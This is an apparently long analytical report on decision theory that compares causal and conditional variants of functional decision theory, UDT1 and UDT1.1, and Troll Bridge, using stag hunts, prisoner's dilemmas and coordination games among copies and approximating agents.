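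The causal variant does better here than Kollin's title suggests. With s = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the partner hunts stag 82% of the time whatever the agent does, which is enough for the causal variant to hunt stag. At this error rate, the causal variant hunts stag once s exceeds about 0.81 and the conditional variant once s exceeds about 0.33, so they disagree only when s is between those values. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the causal variant never cooperates, however confident it is in its partner.

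But it's unclear why a follower of the causal variant would be justified in assigning a high value to s. The theory recommends stag to exact copies, which these hunters are not. Expecting stag and expecting hare are both self-confirming, as they were for exact copies under causal decision theory.

The prisoner's dilemma also reveals a weakness in the conditional variant. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, this variant values each action at twice the partner's probability of cooperating given that action, plus 1 for defection. Here s is now the chance that the ideal theory's output is "cooperate". When s = 0.5 and e = 0.1, cooperation is worth 1.64 and defection 1.36. If s rises to 0.9, the partner cooperates with probability 0.89 when the agent cooperates and 0.5 when it defects. Cooperation is then worth 1.78 and defection 2, so the conditional variant defects as well.

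This is because an agent who is nearly sure the ideal theory recommends cooperation will interpret its own defection as a slip, and the slips are independent. Once the agent knows what the ideal theory recommends, its own act gives it no further evidence about its partner, which statisticians call screening off. Kollin makes the absence of screening off a condition of the argument, but this condition is more demanding than it looks, since it requires the agents to stay unsure about what their own theory recommends. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem. If the agent knows that the ideal theory recommends stag, its partner will join it with probability 0.9, and stag is worth 3.6 under either variant.

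### Could the two approximations count as one?

The simplest defense of the causal variant is that the two agents might be using the same approximation. Kollin accepts this in principle but thinks the probability is far too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference between them separates the nodes. The probability required depends on the game. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, the probability of running the same function has to exceed 1/2, however trusting the agent is. In the stag hunt, it needs to be only 17% for an agent who already gives its partner a 70% chance of hunting stag, and only 4% for one who gives it 74%. Kollin's objection still holds for hunters who start by giving their partner a 50% chance.

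A better reply is that approximations may be exact on easy problems. Perhaps both agents follow the ideal theory perfectly on every problem that takes less than a certain amount of computation, which surely includes a simple two-player game. They would then share a node for the easy problems and have separate nodes only for the hard ones. Kollin answers that both agents would have to separate easy problems from hard ones at exactly the same point. If their lists of easy problems differed by even one entry, the lists would be different statements, and an agent with more computing power would presumably have a longer list. Kollin adds that real situations are messy, and that few agents would follow the ideal theory with near certainty in the important ones.

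This answer depends on treating the node as a whole table. The two hunters need to agree only about this stag hunt, so if each problem had its own node, it wouldn't matter where their lists of easy problems end. Kollin objects that situations may vary continuously, which leaves no obvious way to separate one problem from the next, and that a limited agent may not be able to describe its situation in full detail. This is a real difficulty for agents in realistic settings, but it seems much less serious for two hunters who have both recognised a two-by-two game with a threshold of 3/4. The formula of Yudkowsky and Soares has a node for each set of beliefs and observations. This is much finer than a table for the whole theory, but it brings back the trouble with voters who remember different breakfasts.

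Agents might also converge on the same obvious shortcuts, much as two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station. Kollin responds that this helps the conditional variant more, since any convergence raises the correlation, while the causal variant benefits only if the convergence is perfect. A small extension of the model supports this. When s is 0.5, an error rate of 0.2 is too high for either variant to hunt stag. Now suppose that, with probability c, the hunters use an identical shortcut and so make the same errors. The conditional variant hunts stag again once c exceeds 0.22, and the causal variant only once c exceeds 0.5. Kollin also doubts that the stronger of two unequal agents would use the weaker one's shortcut, because it would lose accuracy by doing so.

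Convergence could also fail altogether. Kollin's model describes agents who start from the ideal theory and make concessions, but developers might instead give a system a few basic principles of choice and let it improve from there. Two systems that developed this way from slightly different principles might be only weakly correlated when they met. This counts against both variants, as does the possibility that a weak agent would ignore correlations because they take a lot of computation, and so would behave as if it followed the causal variant, whatever its official theory.

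One ingenious reply uses the arrows from the ideal theory. An agent may not know what the ideal theory recommends, but it knows that its partner is trying to follow it. If the agent reasons as though it were choosing the ideal theory's output, it can treat its partner's choice as depending on that output, with error rate e. In the stag hunt with e = 0.1, setting the output to stag gives q = 0.9 and makes stag worth 3.6.

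Kollin calls this approach "hacky". It is unclear whether the agent really has this influence or is only pretending to, and an agent that knows it is pretending has no reason to act on the pretence. Also, if both agents reason this way, each imagines that it is the ideal agent, facing an approximator that mistakenly believes the same of itself. Each therefore expects the other to cooperate and defects to exploit this.

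That last step works only in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a hunter who expects its partner to hunt stag has no reason to switch to hare, because joint stag pays 4 and hare pays 3. So if both hunters reason as though they were choosing for the ideal theory, they both hunt stag, even if the influence they imagine is not real. The risk is that one hunter reasons this way while its partner assumes even odds of stag or hare and therefore takes the hare.

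A commenter on Kollin's post argued that different software can share a logical node. On this view, logical nodes are "practical constructions" that people add to a causal model so that it usefully describes what happens when they make decisions, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. An agent could therefore draw one node for "what agents like us do in stag hunts", with some noise on each arrow.

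The commenter is right that nothing in the theory forbids this, and Kollin offers no rule that would. But then the choice of graph determines the decision. With s = 0.5 and e = 0.1, stag is worth 3.6 with one noisy shared node and 2 with two separate nodes, although the agent has the same beliefs in both cases about how often the hunters agree. Functional decision theory was supposed to improve on evidential decision theory by distinguishing the correlations that matter from those that don't. If an agent may add a node whenever doing so would be useful, it needs some other way to make that distinction.

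### The claims that Kollin disputes

Kollin objects to two passages in the published papers. In one, Yudkowsky and Soares have an agent reason that it and its twin follow the same course of reasoning, so both will make the same choice. Kollin accepts this for perfect psychological copies but thinks it misleading about almost any other pair. In the other, Levinstein and Soares say that the twin will match the agent because she runs a close approximation of its algorithm. Kollin thinks this is simply wrong and finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough.

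The original contains no such explanation. Levinstein and Soares return to the subject later in the paper, when they consider a predictor that runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. They write that the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary", but this only states what the missing theory of similarity should imply.

Levinstein and Soares, however, describe an approximation *of the agent*, whereas Kollin's twins both approximate an ideal. Kollin agrees that an approximation of the agent would be downstream of it. A predictor in Newcomb's problem who models the agent's own imperfect reasoning therefore depends on that reasoning, and the causal variant has a good argument for taking one box. So the remark by Levinstein and Soares is defensible for predictors, but it is harder to defend for twins, because each twin would have to approximate the other. That would require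 arrows in both directions, and the causal graphs that the theory borrows from Pearl don't allow loops.

Dependence in only one direction could still support cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose the second hunter's program copies the first hunter's output with 10% noise. The first hunter hunts stag because she can expect the second to follow 90% of the time. A second hunter who could choose freely would have no influence on the first, but she would also want to hunt stag if she expected the first to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma she would defect.

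In an earlier footnote that Kollin doesn't quote, Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if the opponent is guaranteed to match the agent's choice nine times in ten and do the reverse the rest of the time. Kollin's argument does not refute this recommendation as written, because the guarantee holds whatever the agent does. Their paper represents its 80% partner with a graph in which the partner's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. In the stag hunt, a partner with the same 90% guarantee makes stag worth 3.6 under both variants.

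Two approximators can match just as often without either being a mirror. With s = 0.5 and an error rate of about 5% each, they agree 90% of the time. The conditional variant still values stag at 3.6, but the causal variant values it at 2. An agent using the causal variant therefore needs to know how the match arises as well as how often it occurs. Soares and Fallenstein say that working out the graph for a faulty mirror is harder than finding all the exact copies of an algorithm. They also ask, but don't answer, what should happen to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

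In his reply to MacAskill, *FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, Demski concedes that functional decision theory takes both boxes more often than its supporters would like when a predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm. He treats this as an extra requirement on any future account of logical counterfactuals, not as an objection to the whole project. This is a reasonable way to do research, but until an account meets the requirement, two approximators who follow the causal variant have no reason to treat their choices as linked.

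Demski also doubts that logical dependence is harder to learn than physical causation. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. It might similarly learn a partial dependence on a rough copy, although he warns that structure learned this way would be accidental and unprincipled.

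### The price of conditioning

Soares and Fallenstein warn that adopting the conditional variant, the obvious response to these problems, could bring back the problems of evidential decision theory. Conditioning on an act with probability zero is undefined, and making the probability small but positive is not enough. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the best action can look worse than the inferior one.

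The same thing can happen in a stag hunt with a perfectly reliable partner. Suppose the agent expects to hunt hare unless cosmic rays have damaged it, and that repairing the damage reduces its payoff by 2. Conditional on hunting stag, it expects 4 from the hunt minus 2 for repairs, so it prefers hare, which yields 3. But choosing stag would not damage its circuits, and an undamaged agent that hunted stag would get the full 4. The correlation between hunting stag and being damaged is spurious, like the one between paying the blackmailer and having no termites, and the causal variant ignores it.

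Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a harder case from the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, one that involves no outside accident. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay put and get 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, making the agent lose 10, but only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

In the version with probabilities, the agent is certain of anything it can prove. It takes the action with the highest conditional expected value, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. It also has an emergency rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing probability zero. The rule is meant to keep the agent from becoming certain that it won't take some action, because it couldn't then condition on that action. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the emergency rule, which can happen only if the agent's logic is inconsistent.

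The agent can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of what it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the emergency rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the result is −10.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
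5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X" can prove X itself. So there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.

The agent finds the proof and does not cross. The size of the loss makes no difference, because the proof makes the agent certain of the worst outcome if it crosses. Even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, it would refuse a crossing that would have gained it 10. A version that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

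A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if crossing would show that its logic is broken, and broken logic makes the troll destroy the bridge, the agent had better not cross. Demski found this less obviously sane and compared it with chess. A player considering a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. This diagnosis seems right, and it also fits the cosmic ray case, since in both cases the agent rejects an unlikely action because of what taking it would reveal about the agent.

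A stag hunt can have the same structure. The partner inspects the agent's reasoning and hunts stag unless the agent's choice of stag came from the emergency rule. Stag is then worth 4 in the ordinary case and 0 in an emergency. The proof still holds with 0 in place of −10 and 3, the payoff for hare, in place of 0, and the conditional variant hunts hare even though its partner would have hunted stag with it.

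The causal variant can escape, because its estimate of what would happen if it crossed doesn't have to follow from a proof that crossing leads to disaster. But Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, doesn't recommend it. He argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it accepts one by one that together guarantee it a loss, whenever its estimate of what an action would bring about differs from its expectation given that it takes the action. The two differ for the causal variant in the first example, which values stag at 2 but expects a payoff of 3.28 given that it hunts stag.

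Demski proposes computing the two estimates separately but requiring them to agree in real situations. At the bridge, the agent would start with both estimates for crossing at 10. In the hypothetical where a proof of disaster exists, the conditional estimate would fall to −10, but the other could stay at 10, so the agent would still cross for an ordinary reason. Step 2 of the argument then fails, so there is no proof of disaster and the two estimates still agree in the real situation. For the two approximators, the same requirement would make both estimates for stag 3.28, so they would hunt stag. When Demski proposed this, he had not yet constructed a theory that works this way.

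Kollin is unsure what lesson to draw from Troll Bridge and claims only that the conditional variant is better, other things being equal, for anyone who wants similar agents to cooperate reliably. Each variant is correct by its own standard of expected utility, and Kollin knows of no neutral measure of performance for deciding between them. Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent. A defender of the causal variant can reject that assumption in the prisoner's dilemma, but has much less reason to reject it in the stag hunt.

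## Copies of one program placed in different positions

Two identical copies of a program can receive different inputs. For example, they may be placed in different rooms or shown cards with different numbers. Different inputs are enough to break the version of updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Dai found the fault in 2010 and repaired it.

### The numbered copies

In Dai's problem, an agent learns that someone has just copied it and that each copy has a number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

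McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions of the algorithm. Dai now calls the original UDT1. It takes an input X and scores every possible output Y:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of how the programs that describe the world might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm returns Y on input X. M is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified. The algorithm returns the output with the highest score.

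To score its options, copy 1 needs a belief about how its own output, S(1), bears on the other copy's output, S(2).

- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 scores both options at $0, so its tie-break decides, and we can say it picks A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A. Both get nothing.
- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Copy 1 now scores both options at $10 and again picks A by tie-break. So does copy 2. Both expected $10, and both get nothing.

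Treating the outputs as independent doesn't help. If each copy thinks the other will choose A with probability p, then A is worth $10(1 − p) and B is worth $10p, so both copies prefer the same letter, or are indifferent if p = 1/2. If each copy tossed its own fair coin, they would get $5 each on average.

UDT1 can succeed if M treats the two numbers differently. Each copy makes the right choice if copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 returns, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 returns. One defender of UDT1 proposed beliefs like these in the discussion of Dai's problem. A critic objected that a builder who can choose M freely can make UDT1 do anything, so finding an M that wins explains little. The defender answered by trying to derive such beliefs from general conditions. M must assign a certain outcome to each output, and its prediction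 for the output the algorithm actually returns must be correct. Its prediction for the other output must match what would happen if someone changed only that copy's answer. Only beliefs that win the $10 meet these conditions.

In the stag hunt, however, the same conditions allow a bad result. Suppose two numbered copies both hunt hare. Each is certain that the other hunts hare, correctly expects a payoff of 3, and correctly predicts that it would get 0 if it alone switched to stag. Their beliefs meet every condition, even though both would get more by hunting stag together.

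### Choosing the whole mapping first

Dai's repaired algorithm, UDT1.1, scores complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm implements the mapping f, and the score of f is Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The algorithm finds the best mapping, f\*, without using its input X, and then returns f\*(X).

With two inputs and two options there are four mappings.

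| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, it picks "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy computes this mapping and looks up its own number, so copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. The same tie-break made UDT1 fail when it chose a single letter, but it is harmless here because it chooses a whole mapping that both copies can share.

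The program can store a copy's number unread, choose the mapping and then read the number. The copy then chooses before it knows its number, so it doesn't have to ignore something it has read or be held to an earlier promise.

The repair requires much more computation in larger problems. *UDT1.01* (2024) considers an agent that receives a series of observations and must plan for every possible series. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations to plan for and 2¹⁰²³ policies, roughly 10³⁰⁸. In general, the agent can't skip any policy, since an environment could give a high reward for exactly one policy and a low reward for all the others. *UDT1.01* also points out that the agent's prior must already contain an enormous amount of information about how the environment responds to each policy, and that nobody has explained where this information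 comes from.

### Hunting stag with itself

Demski says UDT1.1 agrees with UDT1 in many cases but ensures that an agent can "hunt stag with itself". For example, the copies in the standard stag hunt could be numbered, and the agent could value their average payoff. An agent that cares only about the copy it turns out to be would do the same calculation, provided it assigns each number equal probability and doesn't update on the number it reads.

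| On 1 | On 2 | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Stag on both" is the single best mapping, so UDT1.1 doesn't need a tie-break. That makes the stag hunt easier than Dai's problem, where the copies must also settle which copy picks which letter.

Whether UDT1 hunts stag here depends on M. If the copies' outputs always match under M, stag is worth 4 and hare is worth 3, so UDT1 hunts stag. If M holds the other copy's chance of hunting stag fixed at p, stag is worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so UDT1 hunts stag only when p exceeds 3/8. An agent that starts out expecting its copy to hunt hare therefore hunts hare too. The threshold is below the usual 3/4 because hunting hare can leave the other copy hunting stag alone, and that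 copy's payoff now counts too.

*Updateless Decision Theory* has a similar example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent receives the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. UDT1 can choose $10, depending on its prior, while UDT1.1 always chooses $20.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for functional decision theory has the same weakness as UDT1. The copies read different numbers, so they have separate nodes, and setting one node doesn't change the other copy's action unless the graph links the two. Whether the agents choose actions or policies can therefore determine whether two identical programs hunt stag, although Yudkowsky and Soares say this choice makes no difference in their paper.

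### When a policy is only locally best

Even if all of an agent's copies want the same thing, they can settle on a policy that no copy could improve by changing only its own action. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) formalizes the relation between such policies and the best one.

Taylor's model moves through a series of states until it reaches an end state, which has some utility. At each step the agent makes an observation and acts, with no memory of earlier steps, so its policy can depend only on the current observation, though it may randomise. The model is "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from its environment. It represents copies of a program as separate occasions on which a single agent acts. In the numbered stag hunt, the agent sees "1" and chooses, forgets this, then sees "2" and chooses again.

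UDT, in Taylor's terms, picks the policy with the highest expected utility from the start. Taylor compares this with a local test based on causal decision theory. After making an observation, an agent may not know which state it is in, so it weights each state that fits the observation by how often it expects to visit that state under its current policy. This applies the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possibilities containing more occasions like the present one. The agent then works out which action would be best if it changed its action on this occasion only and followed the policy on every other. A policy passes if it uses only actions that are best by this standard.

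Taylor proved that every globally best policy passes. The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose a policy fails the test, so that on some observation it sometimes takes action a although action b scores higher.
2. Move a very small amount of probability from a to b on that observation.
3. The effect on total expected utility is approximately the gain from b over a, summed over every expected visit to a state with that observation, times the probability moved.
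4. That sum is proportional to the average the agent used in the local test, which favoured b, so the change raises total expected utility.
5. The original policy was therefore not globally best.

The converse is false, as the numbered stag hunt shows. "Stag on both" averages 4 and passes the test. "Hare on both" averages only 3 but also passes, because changing the answer on one number lowers the average to 1.5. So the theorem shows that a causal agent with the right beliefs about its location has no reason to abandon the best policy, but it doesn't show how the agent would find that policy.

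Dai gave a starker example in a comment on Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). A driver passes two exits that look identical. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should keep going, but the policy "always exit" also passes Taylor's test. A driver with that policy must be at the first exit, and one who drove past it just this once would leave at the second and get 0. UDT1 avoids this mistake because changing its output changes what the driver does at both exits.

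Demski wrote that causal decision theory with SIA was equivalent to UDT1, then corrected the post after Dai's comment. Dai ranked the theories by how well they let an agent coordinate with itself. The causal version can't guarantee coordination even between copies that observe the same thing. A matching evidential version can, but it can't coordinate copies that observe different things. UDT1 can probably coordinate some copies with different observations, but others seem to need UDT1.1.

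A commenter on Taylor's post noted that the result appears in a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, the economists who introduced the forgetful driver. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls a policy ratifiable if it is causally optimal for an agent that assumes it follows that same policy. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues treat many running instances of one source code as a single forgetful player. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even in games where the player has only one possible observation, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

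*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share a payoff and all use the same strategy. It shows that if no small change to the common strategy helps, then no member can gain by switching alone, even to a very different strategy. But in many games the team could still gain if several members switched in different ways. In Dai's problem without the numbers, for example, copies that each toss a fair coin average $5. Neither can improve on this alone, but they would get $10 each if one took A and the other B. With the numbers, identical programs can make that joint change.

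### Does policy selection choose between equilibria?

One can read Taylor's theorem as describing a game with shared payoffs in which the copies are the players, the policies that pass the test are the equilibria, and UDT1.1 selects the best equilibrium. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, rejected this reading in the discussion under his 2018 post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. He thought UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not select among them. He offered two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

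In the first game, both players win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has a better and a worse equilibrium, so the players need a way to select between them, and Slepnev says that UDT1 can do this. In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev says that this game has only one equilibrium but that reaching it takes UDT1.1.

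He assumes agents that act on proofs. On his account, UDT1 looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe X take this action, I get this utility". In the first game nobody receives an instruction, so such an agent can prove that pressing 2 yields $200. In the second, an agent told to press button 1 can't prove that obeying yields $500. The statement covers only instances that saw the same instruction, and the other player may have been told something else. UDT1.1 looks for statements about whole mappings, and it can prove that "press whichever button they name" yields $500.

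His opponent answered that globally best policies are equilibria in Taylor's framework, so choosing one means choosing an equilibrium. On this view, a UDT1 agent solves the first game only if it already believes that the players' choices match, and UDT1 does not guarantee that belief. The opponent also doubted that the second game needs UDT1.1, since a player should obey unless obeying makes the other player less likely to obey.

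The payoffs make the opponent's argument about the second game even stronger. Obeying guarantees at least $100, and disobeying can never yield more than $100. An agent that weighs probabilities will therefore obey regardless of what it believes about the other player, unless it is certain that the other will do the opposite of what it does, in which case it is indifferent. Only an agent that insists on proof needs UDT1.1 here. Slepnev accepted that the distinction might become fuzzy for agents that rely on mathematical intuition, and said that nobody could tell without a formal account of that intuition.

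In the numbered stag hunt, UDT1.1 seems both to make the stag equilibrium reachable and to select it. Suppose each copy cares about its own payoff and acts only on proofs. Under UDT1, a copy can prove that hare yields 3, but it can prove nothing about stag, because the other copy has a different input. It therefore hunts hare. Under UDT1.1, a copy can prove that "stag on both inputs" yields 4 and "hare on both inputs" yields 3, so it picks stag for the higher payoff.

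Slepnev was right, though, that UDT1.1 does more than break ties. He removed the tie from Dai's problem by making both copies prefer one of the two winning arrangements. A proof-based UDT1 still fails, because it can't prove what its own output is worth without considering the other input.

### Shared interests and shared code

Dai described the repair as straightforward only when every agent already has the same source code and preferences. Differences in preference cause problems even if the agents are otherwise identical. In Dai's harder problem, two agents each choose C or D and get nothing if they choose the same letter. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. If each agent selects the mapping that is best by its own preferences, both choose D and get nothing. A tie-break would need a common ranking of the mappings, which the agents do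 not have.

Dai concluded that logical correlation might never be enough to derive a "good and fair" outcome among agents with different preferences, because it had proved too weak to guarantee a good result even for copies with identical preferences. Dai suggested that it might be necessary to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and, at the same time, to work out how to get them to join in.

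A stag hunt avoids this problem because both hunters most prefer to hunt stag together. In his post, Slepnev tries to use such agreement in place of shared code. He argues that when the players' utility functions are identical, they are in a Nash equilibrium if they all use UDT, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected utility for any of them. A player can therefore use UDT without assuming that the others are copies, as long as they are rational enough and have no incentive to cheat. He extends the idea to players with different utility functions, provided some group of them can together secure each member's best outcome. The stag hunt meets this condition, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because each player does best by defecting alone.

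One commenter replied, "You can fail stag hunt." Everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so a hunter who reasons only about equilibria may choose hare. Another commenter pointed out that if the other players have settled on a different answer, a player who follows the best joint policy alone may do worse. Slepnev agreed that he could say at most that a player is justified in assuming the others use UDT, and added that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

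The objection seems right. For two hunters, Slepnev's rule amounts to the payoff-dominance principle that Harsanyi and Selten proposed and Harsanyi later abandoned. Two copies of UDT1.1 are guaranteed to use the same mapping because they run the same program. Without a common program, a hunter has to estimate how likely the partner is to follow the rule, and should hunt stag only if this puts the chance that the partner hunts stag above 3/4.

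## Different partners in unlike roles

Two copies of UDT1.1 can receive different numbers and still coordinate, because both look up their answers in the same table. When different programs fill the two roles, each has its own table. A program that treats the actions in both roles as outputs of one policy then needs a way to match the entries in its own table to those in its partner's. The best joint policy may also leave that program worse off.

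### Two penny games

The problem of matching entries arises even for copies, and it affects superrationality. This is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that ideal reasoners in the same situation will reach the same answer, so each should pick whatever is best if everyone picks it. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* applies the idea to two games. In the matching game, two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An agent facing its exact copy can pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and both win because the copy does the same.

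The anti-matching game, in which both players get 1 if they choose differently, is Dai's problem without the numbers that distinguish the copies. Exact copies win half the time if each can toss an independent coin. If their random number generators also give identical results, they always lose.

Yet the matching game becomes the anti-matching game if "heads" and "tails" are swapped for one player only. Game theorists ordinarily treat such renaming as irrelevant. The post concludes that superrational reasoning depends on what the options are called, and that no future theory of rationality can fix this.

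A commenter replied that whether two games count as the same depends on which features one wants to preserve. The poster thought this explained nothing, since the same reply could excuse a theory whose advice in the prisoner's dilemma varied with sunspots. The comparison seems unfair. Two copies are certain to produce the same output, but its effect depends on how each copy is connected to the world, and renaming one player's options changes that connection.

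Suppose two players who aren't copies each pick the option they list first, and their lists agree with probability m. They win the matching game with probability m and the anti-matching game with probability 1 − m. For exact copies, m is 1, so they always win the matching game and always lose the anti-matching game. For players with unrelated lists, m is 1/2, so the two games are equally hard.

Another commenter proposed letting the players see their numbers, as Dai's copies do. The poster objected that twins who see different numbers won't necessarily act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Policy selection resolves this objection for copies, as it did in Dai's problem.

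A third commenter argued that the games were never the same problem. In distributed computing, which studies separate processes that often run the same algorithm, agreement and symmetry-breaking are distinct tasks. Two copies can break symmetry if they can communicate. Each generates n random bits and sends them to the other. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller number takes one option and the other copy takes the second. If the numbers match, each tosses a coin. This succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 99.9% with ten bits. The poster answered that a perfect copy learns nothing from a message it would have sent itself, which is correct if the random bits are also identical. Non-identical programs are already asymmetric, so symmetry-breaking may be easy for them and agreement hard.

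### Two meeting places

Hunters in a stag hunt may need to agree on where to wait as well as on whether to hunt stag. The following example, like the other worked hunts in this section, is this report's own. Suppose the hunters can catch the stag at either the ford or the oak, but only if both wait at the same place. A hunter who waits alone gets 0, and hunting hare still yields 3. Each program chooses stag and then goes to the place it lists first. One lists places alphabetically and the other by height above the river.

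If the two orderings are unrelated, the hunters meet half the time. Stag is then worth 4 × 1/2 = 2, so each should hunt hare, even though both programs would "choose stag" with certainty. If the partner hunts stag with probability s and its ordering matches the agent's with probability m, stag is worth 4sm. Even when the partner is certain to hunt stag, m must exceed 3/4 for stag to be the better choice. If s is 0.9, m must exceed 0.83.

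A test of similarity that recorded only "stag" or "hare" would therefore overestimate the match probability. Even exact copies can fail to meet if they face each other across a river and call the places "left" and "right". If both go left, they wait at different places, as in the anti-matching game. They would meet if they called the places "upstream" and "downstream".

Two programs can use payoffs to match up "stag" and "hare", whatever names they use internally, but they can't match up the ford and the oak this way because the two places have equal payoffs. If a joint hunt at the ford had a payoff of 4.1, both programs could identify the ford as the better place, but each would still have to expect its partner to act on that fact.

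A shared signal could also help. In the thread on the penny games, a commenter recommended correlated equilibria, in which players act on signals, such as a traffic light, and none gains by deviating from the action its signal indicates. The poster was suspicious of these because the signals already have a meaning that both players understand. Smoke above the oak would not help two programs meet there if one read it as "come here" and the other as "keep away". The commenter answered that in the known results on learning such equilibria, the signal is just the history of play.

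History can create an ordering that the programs did not start with. Suppose each hunter tosses a coin to choose a place until the two meet, and both return to that place from then on. This yields an average of 8.5 over three hunts, compared with 9 for hare, and 12.25 over four hunts, compared with 12. So strangers with no common list can do better hunting stag than hare if they expect at least four hunts and both persist through the early failures.

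### One policy for two seats

Roles are often easier to match than meeting places, because roles usually differ in their payoffs or requirements. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between two clones, one randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. If both cooperate, the inmate gets 3 and the guard gets 4. If both defect, the inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0. If only the inmate defects, the inmate gets 5 and the guard gets −4. If only the guard defects, the inmate gets −5 and the guard gets 6.

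As with the numbered copies, Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula gives the guard and the inmate separate nodes, so both clones defect. Adding a common computation upstream of both nodes doesn't change this, because setting either node cuts it off from that computation.

The poster agreed with a commenter that choosing whole policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, solves the problem. The policy "cooperate in both seats" averages 3.5 per clone, compared with 0.5 for a policy under which only one clone defects and −0.5 for "defect in both seats".

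This solution relies on the players being clones. If a different program plays the guard, the inmate's policy has an entry for "guard" that nobody looks up. Changing that entry affects the actual guard only if the guard's program depends on the same function, or if the two are correlated and the agent follows the conditional variant.

When the dependence holds, one policy for both seats can achieve more than superrationality, which requires every player to take the same action. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, call an action superrationally justifiable if no other shared action would pay any player more. In one of their examples, each player gets 1 if both choose b, 2 if the first chooses b and the second chooses a, and nothing otherwise. Superrationality selects b for both. A policy that can assign a different action to each seat can select b for the first and a for the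 second, which doubles both payoffs.

In a stag hunt with unlike roles, one hunter drives the stag out of the wood and the other waits in ambush. If both do their part, the driver gets 5 and the ambusher gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 in either role, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

| Driver | Ambusher | Driver gets | Ambusher gets | Average over seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
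| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best policy is to hunt stag in both roles. Compared with both hunting hare, it raises the driver's payoff by 2 and the ambusher's by 1, so each hunter can prefer it without valuing the other's payoff or imagining having the other's job.

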